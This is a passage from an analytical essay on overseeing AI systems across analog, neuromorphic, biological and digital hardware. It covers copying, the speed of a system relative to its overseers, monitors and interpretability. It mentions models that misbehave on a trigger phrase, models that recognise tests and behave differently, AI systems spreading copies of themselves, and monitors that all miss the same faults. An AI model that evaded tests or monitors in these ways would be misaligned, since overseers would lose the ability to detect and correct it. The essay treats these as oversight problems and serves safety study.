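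That last figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because the sets overlapped. Two of the three memristors in the target set had already appeared in the same positions during training, and the set that reached 81.8% differed from the target by only one memristor. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a single memristor of a different material at a time. The readout scored 13.8% after an ordinary transfer and 89.4% after training on several devices, about the same as a readout trained on the target memristor itself. The method works best when the new device falls within the range of variation covered in training.

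These experiments suggest that an assessor learns more by asking whether training adapted the system to one particular piece of hardware than by asking whether the chip is analog. Training did this in Thompson's experiment but not in Raghav and colleagues'. A developer can often choose whether it does, and may well consider cost when choosing.

### Scanning, retraining and imitation

In *Hinton*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong using the pseudonym "the gears to ascension" (2023) agreed with Hinton that if a system uses its own hardware errors as part of normal operation, a copy of its internal state will lose small details that add up. But the contributor thought Hinton overestimated how much this would prevent copying, and suggested that an engineer could scan the chip with the kind of equipment used to examine processors, have another AI adapt the scan to the new chip, and then let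 the copy relearn. The contributor didn't think the copy needed to be exact.

For some designs, the scan could be purely electrical. In a single layer that computes *y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, an engineer can set input *j* to 1 and all the others to 0. The outputs are then the weights from input *j*, including the effects of mismatch. A layer with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 measurements, and averaging 100 repeats of each would cut random noise to a tenth. After measuring both chips, the engineer can multiply each old setting by (1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*) to cancel the errors in the calculation above. Scanning a deep network would require extra wires to its middle layers, and designers could include these wires from the start. Thompson's circuit would be much harder to scan because nobody had a list of the physical effects that mattered.

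The remaining method needs no access to the inside at all. In distillation, one system learns to imitate another's outputs, and Hinton himself helped to develop it. He explains it in the New Yorker profile with an art teacher who shows the class a Titian and adds that parts of it look oddly like a Raphael. The extra remark teaches more than the name does. Shown a handwritten 7, a teacher network might give a probability of 0.80 to "7", 0.15 to "1" and 0.05 to "9". Training then adjusts the student's own probabilities *q* to reduce

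−(0.80 log *q*₇ + 0.15 log *q*₁ + 0.05 log *q*₉)

This quantity is smallest when the student gives the same three probabilities as the teacher. The student therefore learns that this particular 7 looks rather like a 1, which it couldn't learn from the label "7" alone.

Hinton proposes distillation as the way for an old analog computer to pass its knowledge to a younger one, but he calls education "a slow and painful process". Distillation between chips needn't be as slow as teaching people. Six cells of Jin and Chaffey's circuit settle on an answer in 0.12 milliseconds, so a larger version at a similar speed could supply a student chip with about 8,000 examples a second, provided the student could process them that fast. Harder skills need many more examples.

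The more lasting weakness of distillation is that it copies only the behaviour that somebody thought to ask for. If a system misbehaves only when a message contains one particular phrase, and that phrase never appears in the training examples, the student will probably not learn the fault. That may be welcome for everyday work, but an investigator who wants to know why the original misbehaved can't rely on a student that may lack the fault.

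In the same LessWrong exchange, a commenter called nicky saw no broad use for hardware whose learned state can't be copied, unless it cost several orders of magnitude less than ordinary hardware. Buyers would no longer be able to train a model once and duplicate it. The gears to ascension more or less agreed, and added that most of the benefit comes from putting memory and computation in the same place, which doesn't require an uncopyable chip.

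The strongest reason not to count on mortality as a safeguard seems to be that the physical obstacles to copying a silicon chip look manageable, and anyone who sells analog AI has a commercial reason to overcome them. Zhang and colleagues were working on these obstacles to make their hardware easier to deploy. Hinton's mortal machine would probably exist only if the energy savings were so large that owners accepted the loss of copying, or if somebody chose to forgo copying for safety.

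### Copying living tissue

The starting material for a neuron culture is easy to copy. Stem cells divide, so a laboratory can freeze some and grow a new culture from the same line years later. But the line preserves only DNA, not the changes that learning makes to the tissue, so each new culture has to be trained separately. Mature neurons don't divide, so a trained neuron can't pass on even its own share of those changes. Lifting the cells off the electrodes to grow them elsewhere would tear apart the connections between them.

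To read out what a particular culture has learned, a laboratory would need something like a connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse. Technicians first fix the tissue with chemicals, which kills it, and stain it with heavy metals. A machine then cuts it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. If each point in the image covers 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres and takes up one byte, the images of a cubic millimetre of tissue fill about 1,600 one-terabyte drives.

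In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Correcting the map alone took around 33 person-years. A CL1 holds nearly six times as many neurons, so correcting a map of its culture would take about 190 person-years at the same rate, although tracing software has improved since then. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost billions of dollars. If the total were $10 billion, mapping the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would cost about $140 each. At that rate, mapping one CL1 culture would cost about $115 million, while the machine sells for $35,000. A thin, flat culture should be easier to map than a brain, so this estimate is probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

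Cheaper mapping would not be enough to copy a culture. The size of a synapse in an electron microscope image partly indicates its strength, but the image leaves out much of what determines how readily a neuron fires. Nobody knows how to grow a second culture to match a map, either. At most, someone could use the map to build a digital simulation, and mapping the culture would destroy the original. If the simulation worked, anyone could copy its file, and the difficulty of copying the tissue would no longer protect anybody.

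Distillation is the easiest option. An engineer could stimulate a culture in thousands of different ways, record the spikes and train a digital network to predict them. At one stimulus per second, a day yields 86,400 examples. But the culture changes during the day, partly because of the stimulation, so the network would learn an average of several slightly different versions of the culture. This might be good enough for a simple task. Transferring a skill from one culture to another is harder still, because the second culture has to learn it and may respond to training as unevenly as Robbins and colleagues' organoids did.

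### What copies do for the people in charge

The obvious danger of copying is that a system can spread. It is much harder for an owner to find and stop ten thousand copies in different countries than one machine, and a thief needs only one copy to make more. Hinton told The Spectator that if several highly capable AIs competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, as a more infectious virus does. For now, people decide how many copies of a model to run, so the competition is mostly for customers. His point would apply much more strongly to systems that could obtain computers and install themselves.

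Even if a system has no such ambition, its developer cannot correct or delete copies that other people have downloaded. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton describes the public release of large models' weights as "crazy" because people can retrain the models for their own purposes.

But in the same interview, Hinton says he is less worried than other people about AI systems that discriminate, because an examiner can freeze the weights and measure the discrimination. Suppose a program recommends which prisoners should get parole. The examiner can give it the same file twice, changing only the prisoner's race, and attribute any consistent difference in its recommendations to that change. The test would work less well on a human official, who would remember the first file. Hinton adds that people change their behaviour when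 they notice they are being measured. He calls this the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker whose engines ran more cleanly during emissions tests. He is too optimistic about AI here, because freezing the weights stops a model from learning during a test, but a capable model may still recognise from the wording that it is being tested and behave differently.

Copies also make it practical to look for rare failures. If a system fails once in every 10,000 tries, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tries is

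1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Raising this to 95% takes about 30,000 tries. A developer can divide them among a thousand digital copies, each starting from the same state, and finish quickly. A culture that takes five seconds over each try would need almost 42 hours of continuous work, and it would change along the way. If it failed on try 20,000, nobody could return it to its earlier state and repeat that try. Another laboratory could check the finding only on a different culture, which might not have the fault. With a digital model, the second laboratory needs only the weights, the input and the program's settings. The saved weights can also serve as a backup.

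Because digital copies are identical, a flaw in one is present in all of them, and a single attack may work on every copy. But the developer has to find the flaw only once and can send the same correction to every copy. Machines that learned separately are less likely to fail all at once, but each has to be tested separately. If ten thousand analog robots had each learned on a chip with its own physical irregularities, their owner would have ten thousand different systems to test, and a pass by one robot would be only weak evidence that the next would pass.

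## Compare the system's speed with that of its overseers

A robot that has passed its tests can still go wrong at work, and its owner then needs time to notice the problem, understand it and step in. If the overseer takes a time *T* to respond, and the system takes a time *t* over each action, the number of actions it completes in the meantime is

*N* = *T*/*t*

An action here is a choice that affects something outside the system, such as moving a motor or sending an email. When *N* is below one, the overseer can step in before the next action. The larger *N* is, the more actions the overseer may have to undo.

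*T* varies widely. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, but minutes to read a log and decide whether something is wrong. An automatic monitor can respond in milliseconds, as long as it detects the problem.

### Fast components, slow decisions

A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron seldom fires more than a few hundred times a second. Neither figure gives *t*, because one action may take a handful of these events or trillions, and many can happen at once. *The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) treats the speed of a machine's physical dynamics as only one of several traits that determine which algorithms suit it.

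Neuromorphic hardware can work much faster than the brains of the people overseeing it. *Real-time processing of analog signals on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (Stradmann, Schemmel and colleagues, 2026) describes a model owl that uses the BrainScaleS-2 chip to turn towards sudden noises. Its two microphones are 51 millimetres apart, so a sound from one side reaches the nearer one up to 149 microseconds before the other. Each microphone sets off a spike along its own chain of neurons, and the two chains run in opposite directions. The spikes coincide at a point that depends on which microphone picked up the sound first, and a detector neuron there fires. Each neuron in a chain adds a delay of about 4 microseconds. Biological neurons are roughly a thousand times slower, so a simple chain of them could not measure such small differences.

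The chip produces its answer half a millisecond after the sound arrives. A small program on the chip then waits 200 milliseconds for the activity to die away before it accepts another sound. The owl therefore makes at most five decisions a second, which a person could nearly match. Its motor also takes longer to turn than the chip takes to produce an answer.

But one line of software sets that pause. If somebody cut it to a millisecond, and the leftover activity caused no trouble, the chip could make more than 600 decisions a second. An assessor should record both the current rate and the rate that different settings would allow.

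The Loihi 2 system that learns to recognise objects has a similar gap. Hajizada and colleagues found that the chip takes 0.33 milliseconds to classify a video frame and learn from it, or about 3,000 frames a second. This excludes the graphics processor's work and the time to move data on and off the chip. With a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, the chip would be idle 99% of the time.

### What happens in a five-minute review

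All 12 of Zhou and colleagues' best settings for their living cultures used four ticks per move, at one or two ticks a second, so the culture received its signal for two to four seconds before each move. Feedback then lasted twice as long, so a full step took 6 to 12 seconds and 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes. Splitting the steps into five episodes added four two-minute rests. At 6 to 12 seconds a step, a culture makes 25 to 50 moves during a five-minute review.

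Much of this slowness comes from the design of the experiment. Zhou and colleagues also tried settings that allowed only half a second per move before feedback, but none of these reached the final 12, possibly because the slowest signal in those trials was only two to five pulses a second, depending on the setting, so half a second allowed at most three pulses. In the first round of trials, however, fewer ticks per move went with better scores, so it is unclear what pace suits the tissue best. People's brains use the same kinds of cells, and people can choose between simple responses in under a second, so a better interface could probably make cultures much faster.

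Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, the testing company Artificial Analysis reports that the model, which Anthropic released in September 2026, writes 62 tokens a second. At that speed, it can write about 14,000 words in five minutes, which would take a reviewer nearly an hour to read.

Its actions per minute depend on how much it writes for each one. At its lowest effort setting, the model takes 2.27 seconds to begin its answer and then produces 55 tokens a second. An action that needs *n* tokens therefore takes

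*t* = 2.27 + *n*/55 seconds

plus however long the resulting command takes to run. A short command of 100 tokens takes about 4 seconds, and a 1,000-token edit to a program takes about 20. Five minutes is enough for 73 of the short commands or 15 of the long edits.

| System | Time per action or answer | Number in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Living culture steering on a grid (Zhou and colleagues) | 6–12 seconds | 25–50 |
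| Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort, 100–1,000 tokens per action (Artificial Analysis) | 4–20 seconds | 15–73 |
| BrainScaleS-2 turning towards sounds (Stradmann and colleagues) | 0.2 seconds | up to 1,500 |
| Loihi 2 with a 30-frame-a-second camera (Hajizada and colleagues) | 33 milliseconds | 9,000 |
| Loihi 2 with no wait for data | 0.33 milliseconds | about 900,000 |

By this count, a dish of neurons and one of the most capable language models are about equal, but the count doesn't measure how much each action can do. The culture can only turn or move forward on a small grid, while the language model can use one action to start a program that runs at the full speed of the processor and sends ten thousand emails. A useful estimate of *N* has to include the actions of any programs the system starts.

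Tokens per second, like the speed of a neuron, can also be a misleading guide to how quickly a system completes a task. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 19 minutes per benchmark task at its highest effort setting and 9 minutes at the next one down, although it generated tokens at nearly the same speed in both. In simulated tests of computer use, OpenAI reported about 40 minutes per task for the same model, down from 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A five-minute review would take about an eighth of those 40 minutes, so a reviewer who checked regularly could catch some mistakes before the task ended, though the next model may leave less time for this.

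### Brain-like chips can outrun brains

A machine modelled on the brain can run slower or much faster than the brain itself. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) compares many attempts to simulate one small patch of cortex containing about a hundred thousand neurons. In 2018 the digital neuromorphic machine SpiNNaker needed 20 seconds to simulate one second of activity. A year later, better software brought the same kind of hardware up to real time. By 2023 a single graphics card ran the patch nearly four times faster than real time, and a cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips ran it 20 times faster. BrainScaleS, the predecessor of the owl's chip, runs 10,000 times faster than biology, though only a reduced version of the patch fits on it.

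Loihi 2 has no fixed speed either. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) loaded a simplified model of the whole fruit-fly brain onto 12 of the chips. When they stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and left the rest quiet, simulating one second of brain activity took 12 milliseconds. When they made every neuron fire about 40 times a second and used finer time steps, it took 5.8 seconds. The same wiring on the same chips ran from about 80 times faster than a fly's brain to nearly six times slower. An owner who times such a system only under a heavy load will underestimate how quickly it can act when few neurons are firing.

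Analog chips get their speed from their physical components. After a disturbance, the voltage of a simple neuron circuit settles back with a time constant of

*τ* = *C*/*g*

where *C* is the capacitance that stores charge and *g* is the conductance through which it leaks away. Wang and colleagues gave their model fly neurons a time constant of 20 milliseconds, while Stradmann and colleagues set theirs to 15 microseconds. Chip designers can choose small capacitors and large conductances. Nobody can change a living cell's membrane by anything like that factor.

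### Learning speed and the number of copies

A system that acts slowly may need less experience to learn than one that acts quickly. Zhou and colleagues' cultures learned from fewer moves than the deep Q-network, but their five episodes took between 23 and 38 minutes, including rests. At a thousand moves a second, a modest rate for such a small program, the network would make 600 moves, four times the cultures' total, in less than a second.

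An accelerated chip running a thousand times faster than biology could, in principle, complete a year of biological learning in about nine hours. It would need a simulated world that ran equally fast, because a robot learning in the real world would be limited by the speed of physical events, such as a kettle boiling.

Learning speed matters to an overseer because it determines how long a test result stays valid. A language model with fixed weights can take thousands of actions and still have the same weights that the developer tested, although its context and notes change. A neuromorphic chip or living neural culture that keeps learning while in use may need another test after an hour, even if it has acted only a few hundred times.

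With *K* copies running at once, *N* becomes *KT*/*t*. If an agent needs 300 tokens per action, it takes 39 actions in five minutes. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each needs six and a half minutes to check them, and so falls only slightly behind. A thousand such agents would produce 39,000 actions in the same time, which would take 108 hours to review, even though no individual agent is any faster. Digital copies are easy to add, whereas somebody has to grow and train each extra culture.

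Overseers can also run many copies of an automatic monitor. If these checked all 39,000 actions and passed on the most suspicious 1%, people would have 390 to review. That is 65 minutes of work, so thirteen reviewers could keep up. But the reviewers would be relying on the monitors to detect trouble in the other 99%, and a thousand copies of one monitor would all miss the same problems.

### Who sets the pace

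An overseer who cannot respond any faster can try to slow the system down. On a digital computer this is easy. The owner can limit how many steps a program takes per minute, or run it one step at a time and check each result before allowing the next. The software around an agent can also hold an action until somebody approves it, which brings *N* below one for that kind of action however fast the processor is. Waiting does not harm the model, since its weights and context stay the same. But reviewing takes time and attention, and someone who has to approve 39 actions every five minutes will soon stop reading them, so it makes sense to hold only the actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

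Commercial pressure mostly favors faster systems, and a speed limit is of little use if the people who want more speed can change it. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 5 that runs at roughly 2.5 times its standard 53 tokens a second, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A customer who turns it on raises the model's output during a five-minute review from about 16,000 tokens to 40,000.

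Loihi 2 works in discrete time steps, so its owner can in principle slow it down or step through its work. Monitoring may also slow it. Wang and colleagues found that counting spikes slowed the fly simulation considerably, because the chips had to coordinate with their small embedded processors. They turned the counters off when they measured speed, so their fastest times are for an unmonitored network.

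BrainScaleS-2's analog circuits run continuously, so the operator can't pause them between steps but can choose their speed beforehand. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes the acceleration as adjustable, and *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) explains that users can lower it from the default factor of 1,000 within the range of the circuits. A tenfold reduction, if the circuits allowed it, would leave the chip a hundred times faster than biology. It would also change the circuits' settings, so the owner should test the network again afterwards. An analog chip with fixed capacitors and conductances wouldn't offer this choice. For most purposes it is simpler to limit the digital parts around the analog circuits, as the pause in the owl's program does.

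Living tissue has no speed setting, and although cooling slows cells down, it also changes how they behave and can damage them. The computer connected to a culture can send signals less often, or hold back a move until someone approves it, but the neurons keep firing and changing in the meantime. Delay could also interfere with learning, because feedback normally begins as soon as the culture makes a move. If approval took five minutes, the activity that produced the move would have ended long before the feedback arrived, and the culture might learn nothing from it or learn the wrong thing.

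Nobody can run neurons a thousand times faster than they run in nature, which gives the overseers of living tissue one lasting advantage. Better electrodes may eliminate the 12-second step, but this speed limit would remain even in a far more capable culture. The limit applies only to the cells, however, and a single output from the tissue could still start an ordinary program that runs at full digital speed.

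## Test how much of the inside can be read and understood

An overseer who has time to step in still needs to know what has gone wrong, and a system's actions don't always show it. For example, a parole program might make sensible recommendations for a bad reason, and an examiner who saw only the recommendations would have no cause to object. To look inside a system, an examiner must be able to do three things: record what happens there, change something and run the system again, and understand the result. The first two depend largely on the hardware, but understanding the result is a scientific problem that remains even when the hardware lets the examiner see everything.

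### Full access on digital hardware

On a digital computer, a program can copy every value inside a neural network. Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download, has about 1.6 million artificial neurons in the layers that researchers study most. Saving all their outputs, at two bytes each, takes up about 3.3 megabytes per token. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes up about 3.3 gigabytes, which is large but fits on a laptop.

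Changing a value is just as easy. An examiner can set one neuron to zero, or give it the value it had for a different prompt, then rerun the model with the same input and weights. Apart from rounding, any difference in the answer must come from that change. Digital neuromorphic chips allow the same kind of experiment, at least when on-chip learning is off, although recording can slow them down.

Only someone with the weights can do any of this. A customer who uses a company's model over the internet sees only the text it produces. A law that gave inspectors the weights would let them record the model's internal activity and intervene in it, but they would still have to work out what their findings meant.

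In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that a full recording of a system may explain little about it. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor and disable any of them, and they analysed the results with standard neuroscience methods.

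When they disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped only one or two. The chip's engineers know that none of its transistors is specific to one game. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and one game may need an operation that another doesn't. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some cells were specific to Donkey Kong. Other analyses also found real but unhelpful patterns, such as transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn.

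The study shows that an examiner can record everything, intervene anywhere and still reach the wrong explanation. It tested only one set of methods on one machine, so better methods might still succeed.

Neural networks have no design documents to check an explanation against, which makes such mistakes harder to catch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some came out positive by chance. An owner who receives an explanation of a model should therefore ask what the same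 method produces when applied to an untrained copy.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

A better check is to use the explanation to predict what an intervention will do. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

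Claude 3.5 Haiku, like nearly all language models, is a transformer. Its attention layers move information between the tokens in a text, and its MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process the information at each token. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city.

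They then measured how strongly each feature influenced the others. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that process both pictures and text, explains the calculation. The program holds the attention patterns and other non-linear steps at the values they had for one particular prompt. This makes the rest of the calculation linear, so the influence of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

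*A* = *a*ₛ (*e*ₜ · *J d*ₛ)

Here *a*ₛ is how active *s* is, *d*ₛ is the list of numbers it passes on, *J* describes what the layers in between do to that list, and *e*ₜ is the pattern that *t* responds to. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. If "Texas" contributes 3 to the feature for saying "Austin", "capital" contributes 2 and everything else together contributes 0.5, the total is 5.5, and the examiner can safely ignore most of the small contributions. The remaining contributions form a diagram, called an attribution graph, of the steps that led to the answer.

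For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed the Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with the capital features to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct association between Dallas and Austin operating alongside these two steps, so the model relied only partly on two-step reasoning.

All of this described the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They had labelled the features before running these tests. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. The team then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

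This is much better evidence than Jonas and Kording could get by disabling transistors, which shows only that the machine needed them. Here the explanation predicted which new answer would replace the old one.

However, the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The features don't reproduce the original model exactly, and the team fills the gap with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, the graphs also can't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

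### Are the neurons readable after all?

Researchers built those 30 million features because they believed that polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, made it too hard to study a network neuron by neuron. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store several concepts in each neuron. If that is right, an examiner has to separate the concepts before studying the network.

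In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this belief rested largely on misread evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped popularise the belief while at OpenAI. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that the two share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also describes neurons in language models that gain related meanings during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think its meanings were arbitrary.

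The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles". The reason is that each neuron multiplies its activation *a* by a fixed vector *v* and adds the result to the information *h* passing through the model:

*h* ← *h* + *a v*

A neuron's positive activation adds its vector and a negative one subtracts it. These two directions, or poles, can have quite different meanings. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. With two poles for each of 1.6 million neurons, that leaves between 65,000 and 130,000 unexplained.

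Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference between 1.7% and 90% partly reflects newer models and better tools, but the two projects also used different standards, so the figures don't show a fifty-fold improvement.

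Later studies support parts of the argument with more careful measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay. Cammarata worked on both. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they tested, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage.

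That figure comes from a fairly easy test, because the alternative passages were random text, and a neuron that responds to the Titanic is unlikely to fire on a random passage. Predicting a neuron's behaviour token by token is harder. Tigges and colleagues replaced strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

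*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name, so the two cases look unrelated from that description alone. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of the model.

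A neuron could add one concept at one time and an unrelated one at another, so the 1% doesn't mean that the other 99% of neurons each have a single purpose. Facts are also still spread across neurons, so a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already traced the steps from city to state to capital using ordinary neurons. This reduces the worry that the two-step reasoning in the Dallas example was an artefact of the imitation network.

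Not everyone shares Cammarata's optimism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because they measure different things. A visitor could learn the main job of nine out of ten people at a large company and still not know why it closed a factory. Explaining a decision requires knowing how the parts worked together on that occasion, which circuit tracing still fails to show for most prompts.

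Larger models also leave more to explain. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their prediction error within the same 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many. Even if every one of those neurons were readable, an examiner might not have time to read them all.

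### What an overseer can do with partial understanding

Partial understanding is already useful for some safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally worked better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that the researchers had altered. This is closer to what an overseer needs, because people can't label examples of a fault they don't know about.

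They also examined "unlearning", which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A quiz would not have revealed this, because a model can fail just as badly whether the knowledge is hidden or removed.

For everyday monitoring, developers mostly rely on the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which is easier to read than their internals. This method is becoming less reliable because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests such models.

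Reading the model's internal activity could partly make up for the loss. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a technique for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. They used it to uncover reasoning that never appeared in the model's output. But they also found that these concepts make up a small part of the model's activity, and that far more of it is automatic processing. A fault in the automatic processing might not show up in either the written reasoning or the concepts.

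These problems come from the size of the models and the way developers train them, not from digital hardware. The hardware lets an examiner record every number inside a model, however little text it produces, but the problems could get worse even with that complete access.

### Explanations on analog chips

An owner might study a model on a digital computer and then run it on an analog chip to save power. Even if the chip gives the same answers, it may reach them in a different way. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027) give a reason to suspect this in *ABNAT*, a paper for a chip-design conference. They simulated transformers on hardware that stores weights as conductances and examined the effect on attention.

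Their main test used a small image classifier. It divides a picture into patches, and its attention layers decide how much information to take from each one. The simulated chip stores a weight as eight binary digits, and errors change each stored digit independently:

stored value × (1 + *σε*)

Here *ε* is a random number, typically between −1 and 1, and *σ* sets the size of the error. With *σ* = 0.2, a digit that should contribute 64 usually contributes between 51 and 77. The simulation also included errors in reading the results.

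The original model scored 86% with mild errors (*σ* = 0.05) but only 2% at *σ* = 0.2. Engineers can prevent much of this drop with noise-aware training, which adds simulated errors during training so that the model learns to give the right answers despite them. This raised accuracy at *σ* = 0.2 to 59%.

Yao and colleagues then compared the attention of the noise-trained model with that of the clean digital original. If the original gives patch *i* a share *p*ᵢ of its attention and the noisy version gives it *q*ᵢ, the difference between them is

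*D* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

which is zero when the two are identical. They looked at pictures that both versions classified correctly, along with a third version that they had trained to preserve the original's attention as well as its answers. For the ordinary noise-trained model, *D* averaged 1.97, and the overlap between its ten most important patches and the original's was only 0.18, where 1 would mean the same ten. The attention-preserving version did better, with a *D* of 0.34 and an overlap of 0.36.

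So an examiner who studied the digital model and concluded that it recognised a bicycle by its wheels could be wrong about the version on the chip, even if that version also labelled the picture "bicycle". The model's confidence would not reveal the change, since the ordinary noise-trained model was more confident than the attention-preserving one on 89% of these pictures, although its attention had moved further from the original's.

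This evidence has some weaknesses. The hardware was simulated, and the noise-trained model had also received extra training, so some of the change in attention may come from the training rather than the noise. Attention patterns are also only part of an explanation, since two models can attend to different patches but use the same kind of evidence. The largest differences occurred at a level of noise that would ruin a language model. At *σ* = 0.2, even after the most effective training, the small language model Pythia-2.8B was about as uncertain as if it had to pick each token from 941 equally likely options. A chip good enough to run a language model would have to be much more accurate, and the model's attention would probably stay closer to the original.

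Matching answers are not enough to show that an explanation of a model still holds after the model moves to a different chip, so the safest approach is to examine the model on the chip that will run it. In the type of chip that Yao and colleagues simulated, converters turn the result of each analog calculation into digital numbers, so an examiner could record those numbers and change them before the next step. Some errors would differ from run to run, so the examiner would have to repeat each experiment and average the results. A chip that keeps its signals analog throughout would need extra wires and converters to provide the same access.

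Yao and colleagues found that attention changed little in the first eight of the classifier's 12 blocks but sharply in the last four, as errors built up. An examiner who could check only part of a similar network should therefore start near the output.

### What sixty electrodes can pick up

An examiner can record far less from living tissue. The CL1 has about 59 usable electrodes, fewer than one for every 13,000 neurons. Each electrode detects only nearby cells and may pick up several at once. Even if each could distinguish ten neurons, the recording would include about 590, less than 0.1% of the culture.

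Electrodes don't read synapses directly. An examiner can stimulate the tissue at one electrode and see how strongly it responds at another, and 59 electrodes make 3,422 such pairs, counting each direction separately. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses, the culture has 800 million, which is more than 200,000 for each measurement. Using several pulses at different times would provide more information, but a huge number of wirings would still fit the results. This is why nobody can read the biological parameters in Zhou and colleagues' model of a culture. They also describe the tissue's transformation of signals as non-invertible, meaning that the output spikes don't determine the input pulses.

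Denser arrays would help a lot. MaxWell Biosystems, a Swiss company, sells one with 26,400 electrodes spaced 17.5 micrometres apart, about the width of a neuron's cell body. That would be one electrode for every 30 neurons in a culture of 800,000, although the array can record from only about a thousand electrodes at a time. Because the electrodes are close together, software can usually tell neighbouring cells apart and sometimes follow a spike as it travels along a nerve fibre. The array covers only about eight square millimetres, so a small culture that fits on it would have more electrodes per neuron.

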